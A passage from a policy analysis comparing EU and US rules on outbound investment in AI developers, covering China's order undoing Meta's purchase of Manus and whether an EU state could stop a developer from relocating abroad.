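Member states had to send the Commission a progress update by 15 July 2025 and a full report by 30 June 2026. Dechert reports that they submitted the updates in July 2025. The recommendation does not require anyone to publish the final reports, and governments may classify details of individual deals. There appears to be no public count of the governments that met the June 2026 deadline, and no public summary of what they found.

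On 3 December 2025, while the review was still under way, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief set out their wider plans in *Strengthening EU economic security*. It lists the outbound recommendation among the EU's existing security tools, next to inbound screening and export controls. It also includes a promise to reduce the risk of technology leaking through investment in sensitive destinations, but its long list of new measures does not include a law on outbound investment.

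Some of those measures could still affect AI developers. The Commission plans to:

- evaluate the dual-use export control regulation, including how to adopt European controls on emerging technologies
- explore a pilot scheme to identify start-ups in critical technologies that are vulnerable to hostile takeovers, and direct them to European investors
- work with financial supervisors to monitor portfolio investments in high-risk areas
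- explore financial support for companies that might fail without an investment that is subject to a screening decision

The last idea could help a developer such as Mistral if France blocked one of its funding rounds, but the Commission has promised only to explore it.

Under the white paper, the Commission was to consider policy responses in autumn 2025. By January 2025, Cleary Trade Watch's *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* (2025) expected no further decision before the second half of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have proposed an outbound investment law since then. It is due to present a trade package on 9 December 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026), but the new instrument announced so far would restrict access to the EU market.

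### The American rule can prohibit deals

The United States has gone further. Its Treasury Department's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025, two weeks before the Commission adopted its recommendation. Boban (2025) compares the two and notes that both respond to risks in the same three technologies, but the American rule regulates investments while the EU is still monitoring them.

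The rule applies to American investors in companies with certain links to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It prohibits some deals and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others within 30 days of completion. The table compares the rule's AI categories with those in the EU recommendation.

| | EU: governments should review | US: investor must notify | US: prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
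| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 | More than 10^25 |
| Biological data | A significant part of the training data, with no compute threshold | No separate category | More than 10^24 operations, using mainly biological sequence data |
| Use | Designed for biotechnology, space or defence | Designed for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, among others; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Designed only for, or intended for, military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use |

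An American fund that bought a large stake in DeepSeek after the release of DeepSeek-V3 would have had to notify the Treasury, because the model's estimated training compute is between the two American thresholds. If DeepSeek had trained a model above the higher threshold, or intended one for military use, the rule would have prohibited the investment.

Under the American system, investors check for themselves whether the rule applies, and the Treasury can order them to sell a prohibited stake. Officials do not normally approve each deal in advance, so this is not investment screening in the usual sense. Self-assessment is quicker for the investor than prior approval, but it depends on how much a Chinese start-up reveals about its training runs and customers.

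The rule also affects some companies in Europe. An American parent must take reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making investments that the parent could not make itself. The Dublin subsidiary of an American technology group therefore already faces limits on investing in Chinese AI that do not apply to an Irish-owned company.

Until December 2025, the programme rested on a presidential order, which a later president could have withdrawn. Congress then wrote the programme into law in the annual defence act. The law extends it to other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and adds hypersonic systems to the technologies it covers. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations, and the existing compute thresholds apply until those take effect.

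### Meta, Manus and a developer that left China

Outbound investment rules usually cover companies that invest abroad but stay based at home, though a government may worry more about a developer that leaves altogether. Manus, a developer of AI agents for tasks such as research and coding, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

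In January 2026, China's commerce ministry began examining whether the sale of Manus complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the company's founders from leaving the country. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it.

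The office that screens foreign investment into China issued the order, so Beijing treated Meta's purchase as an investment in a Chinese business, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. Manus was not a frontier developer, because its agents relied largely on models that other companies had trained. China seems to have cared more about the team, its know-how and the example a successful departure would set.

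China could enforce the order mainly through the people and assets still within its reach, because Meta is American and Manus was based in Singapore. Undoing the sale also could not take back anything Meta's engineers had learned in the four months between the announcement and the order.

### Could an EU country stop a developer from leaving?

Suppose the founders of a French developer with a systemic-risk model want to move the company to California. A common way to do this is to create an American parent company and exchange the shareholders' French shares for shares in the parent. The founders may still run the business, but an American company now owns it.

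France could probably examine this step, because a foreign company would be acquiring control of a sensitive French business. The 2026 regulation's exemption for reorganisations within a group would not apply, since the new parent would add a new country to the ownership chain. France could therefore use inbound screening to gain a say over a company's move abroad.

France would still need a security reason to refuse. China's rules on overseas investment, as the European Commission's white paper describes them, appear to protect a broader "national interest", which Hungary invoked unsuccessfully in the Xella case. France would have a stronger case for imposing conditions if its armed forces used the developer's models.

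France's influence would shrink once the company had moved. If Meta then bought the American parent, France could review the change of control over any remaining French subsidiary, but it would have little left to protect if the researchers and the model weights were already in California.

The founders could also resign, start a new company in San Francisco and invite their colleagues to join them. This would leave no investment to screen, as when Microsoft hired Inflection's team. An EU government could not copy China's reported travel ban just to keep AI experts at home, because EU citizens are free to leave. The old company would decide whether to enforce its confidentiality agreements.

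If the new company also bought the old one's research business, French screening law could apply to that sale. Export controls could cover a transfer of the models, but EU control lists generally do not include language models. A catch-all order would be hard to justify for a civilian company in an allied country.

The outbound recommendation adds no way to stop any of these moves. It might lead the French government to record a new subsidiary in California or a gradual transfer of the developer's assets there. If the developer is leaving because it cannot raise enough money or rent enough computers in Europe, the Commission's plans to connect start-ups with European investors are more likely than the recommendation to persuade it to stay.

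### The case for and against an EU law

The best argument for an EU law is that export controls do not cover everything a developer knows. *Economic security tools*, by the Brussels think tank EPC, describes an "unplugged hole" through which skills and techniques can reach hostile actors without an export. Even Technology Industries of Sweden's *An effective and rational framework for regulating outbound investments* (2026), an industry paper critical of the EU's approach, accepts that the risk is legitimate and that some regulation may be warranted. It also concedes that export controls do not always cover technology at the research stage, before it has a known practical use, and much of the work in an AI laboratory is at that stage.

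Another argument for an EU-wide law is that it would align Europe with the United States. If American funds cannot invest in a Chinese developer, the developer can look for money and advice in Europe, which would weaken the American rule. An EU-wide law would also stop investors from avoiding a strict member state's rules by investing through a subsidiary in a more relaxed one. It might not slow Chinese AI much, because the leading Chinese developers can also raise money at home.

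The main argument against a law is that nobody has publicly shown that harmful European investments are common. The white paper's figures show investment going mostly to the United States and Britain, though they aren't specific to AI. The EPC also doubts whether outbound investment is a problem, and hoped the monitoring would settle the question. If the June 2026 reports contain serious cases, the Commission should be able to publish at least their number and type without identifying any company.

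Technology Industries of Sweden also complains that the EU has not decided what it wants to achieve. A law to stop technology leaking would look different from one to keep investment in Europe or slow a rival's progress. The group would prefer to regulate transfers of sensitive technology, because money alone does not leak technology. That approach suits cases where a developer hands over its training code, but it suits venture capital less well, since an experienced investor may give advice for years without transferring any particular file.

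A broad law could also cut European companies off from knowledge, because they sometimes invest abroad to learn from competitors that are ahead of them. The Swedish group warns that other countries might retaliate by restricting technology or materials that Europe needs, citing China's export controls on rare earths as an example.

If the EU does legislate, the group wants a single regulation with one filing portal, fixed deadlines and a fast track or exemption for allied countries. An exemption for the United States and Britain would have removed at least half of the deals in the white paper's data. It would make the law much cheaper to run but would also let a European frontier developer move to California without a filing.

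Dechert attributes the slow progress partly to investment policy remaining mostly a national responsibility. Legally, that is only partly right. In a 2017 opinion on a trade agreement with Singapore, the Court of Justice held that the EU's power over foreign direct investment covers investment both into and out of the EU. The EU could therefore probably set common rules for direct investment abroad. National governments would still insist on deciding which deals threaten their security, as they did for inbound screening.

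A narrow law looks easier to defend than a general screening system. It could prohibit European companies from giving unreleased model weights, training code or technical help to listed organisations with military links. Technology Industries of Sweden suggests something similar, modelled on the EU's sanctions against Russia, which already ban the sale or licensing of certain trade secrets. Such a law would have stopped the French engineers from going to Shenzhen if their partner was on the list, without requiring officials to review every European laboratory abroad.
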